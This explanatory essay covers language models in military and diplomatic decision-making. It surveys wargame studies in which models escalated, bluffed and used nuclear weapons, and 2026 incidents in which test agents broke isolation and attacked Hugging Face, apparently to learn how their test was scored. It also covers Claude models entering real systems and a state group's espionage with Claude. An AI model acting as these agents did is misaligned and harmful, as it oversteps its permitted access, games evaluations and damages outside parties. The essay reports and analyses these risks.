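Researchers have tested how language models handle a crisis in the role of presidents and generals. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an early study, Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of one model each run an imaginary country for 14 turns, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated at times in ways that were hard to predict, and a few games ended in nuclear strikes. The worst results came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI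 had not trained to be a safe assistant, which an army would be unlikely to use.

That experiment had no human players, so it couldn't show whether people would have done better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how language models and 214 national security experts handled the same fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models largely agreed with the experts on the general approach but differed on particular actions, and were sometimes more aggressive.

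Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders of nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, a model assessed its opponent, announced what it intended to do, and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The models bluffed and anticipated each other's bluffs. At least one side used a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear attacks were rare, but no model gave in, even when losing.

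Twenty-one games are a small sample, and every game began with a nuclear crisis. The models may also have treated the exercise as fiction, in which crises tend to escalate. Companies have since replaced all three models. The results can't show how often a model would start a war, and no government is known to have given a model the power to start one.

These games are more useful as a warning about the advice models give. GPT-5.2 was cautious in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it had a deadline. If a staff officer asked such a model for options and mentioned that the minister wanted an answer by six o'clock, the deadline alone might make the options more violent, and an officer who asked only once would not know.

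### Cyber attacks that nobody ordered

AI agents broke into outside systems several times in 2026 during developers' tests. The largest known case was in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which investigated, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated although they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September in which Claude models entered real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and Anthropic judged that they had recklessly ignored signs that they weren't.

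In the Hugging Face attack, hundreds of agents worked together against a real target, and no person had chosen the target or ordered the attack. In that respect, it went further than any known drone operation. The agents would qualify as an autonomous military force if the definition required only that they act "without human direction."

But a military force also tries to carry out a mission that someone has set, such as holding a bridge or switching off a radar, and nobody wanted Hugging Face attacked. The incident is evidence of both skill and poor control, because a commander could not rely on a unit that abandoned its orders to find out how headquarters would grade it. It should not count as an example of an autonomous force, though it makes it more plausible that someone could build one for cyber operations.

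In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, and that the model had done 80% to 90% of the work. People still picked the targets and made the main decisions, so the model did not carry out a whole mission without human direction. A government that had achieved this would have good reason to keep it secret, and software leaves no physical wreckage for an opponent to examine.

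### Too unreliable for weapons, but not for targeting?

Amodei's case against putting language models in charge of weapons is strong on present evidence. Models that can finish a week's work still fail at some short tasks, and it is hard to predict which ones. In war, an enemy would use decoys and false messages to find those tasks. Unlike an error in a summary, a mistaken strike can't be corrected.

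Language models already influence who gets attacked, even if Claude "can't pull a trigger", as Scientific American puts it. A mistake in a model's ranked list of targets can kill people, just as a mistake in a weapon can, if the officer who approves the list has no time to notice it. Anthropic's two limits allowed this kind of use, and Amodei was proud of the company's work on planning and intelligence. People need to check a model's proposed targets closely if it is too unreliable to select targets by itself.

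Proposing a target is still importantly different from firing on it, because an officer can ask for the original reports, wait for another drone to pass over the warehouse, or say no. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published how often officers reject the targets Maven proposes.
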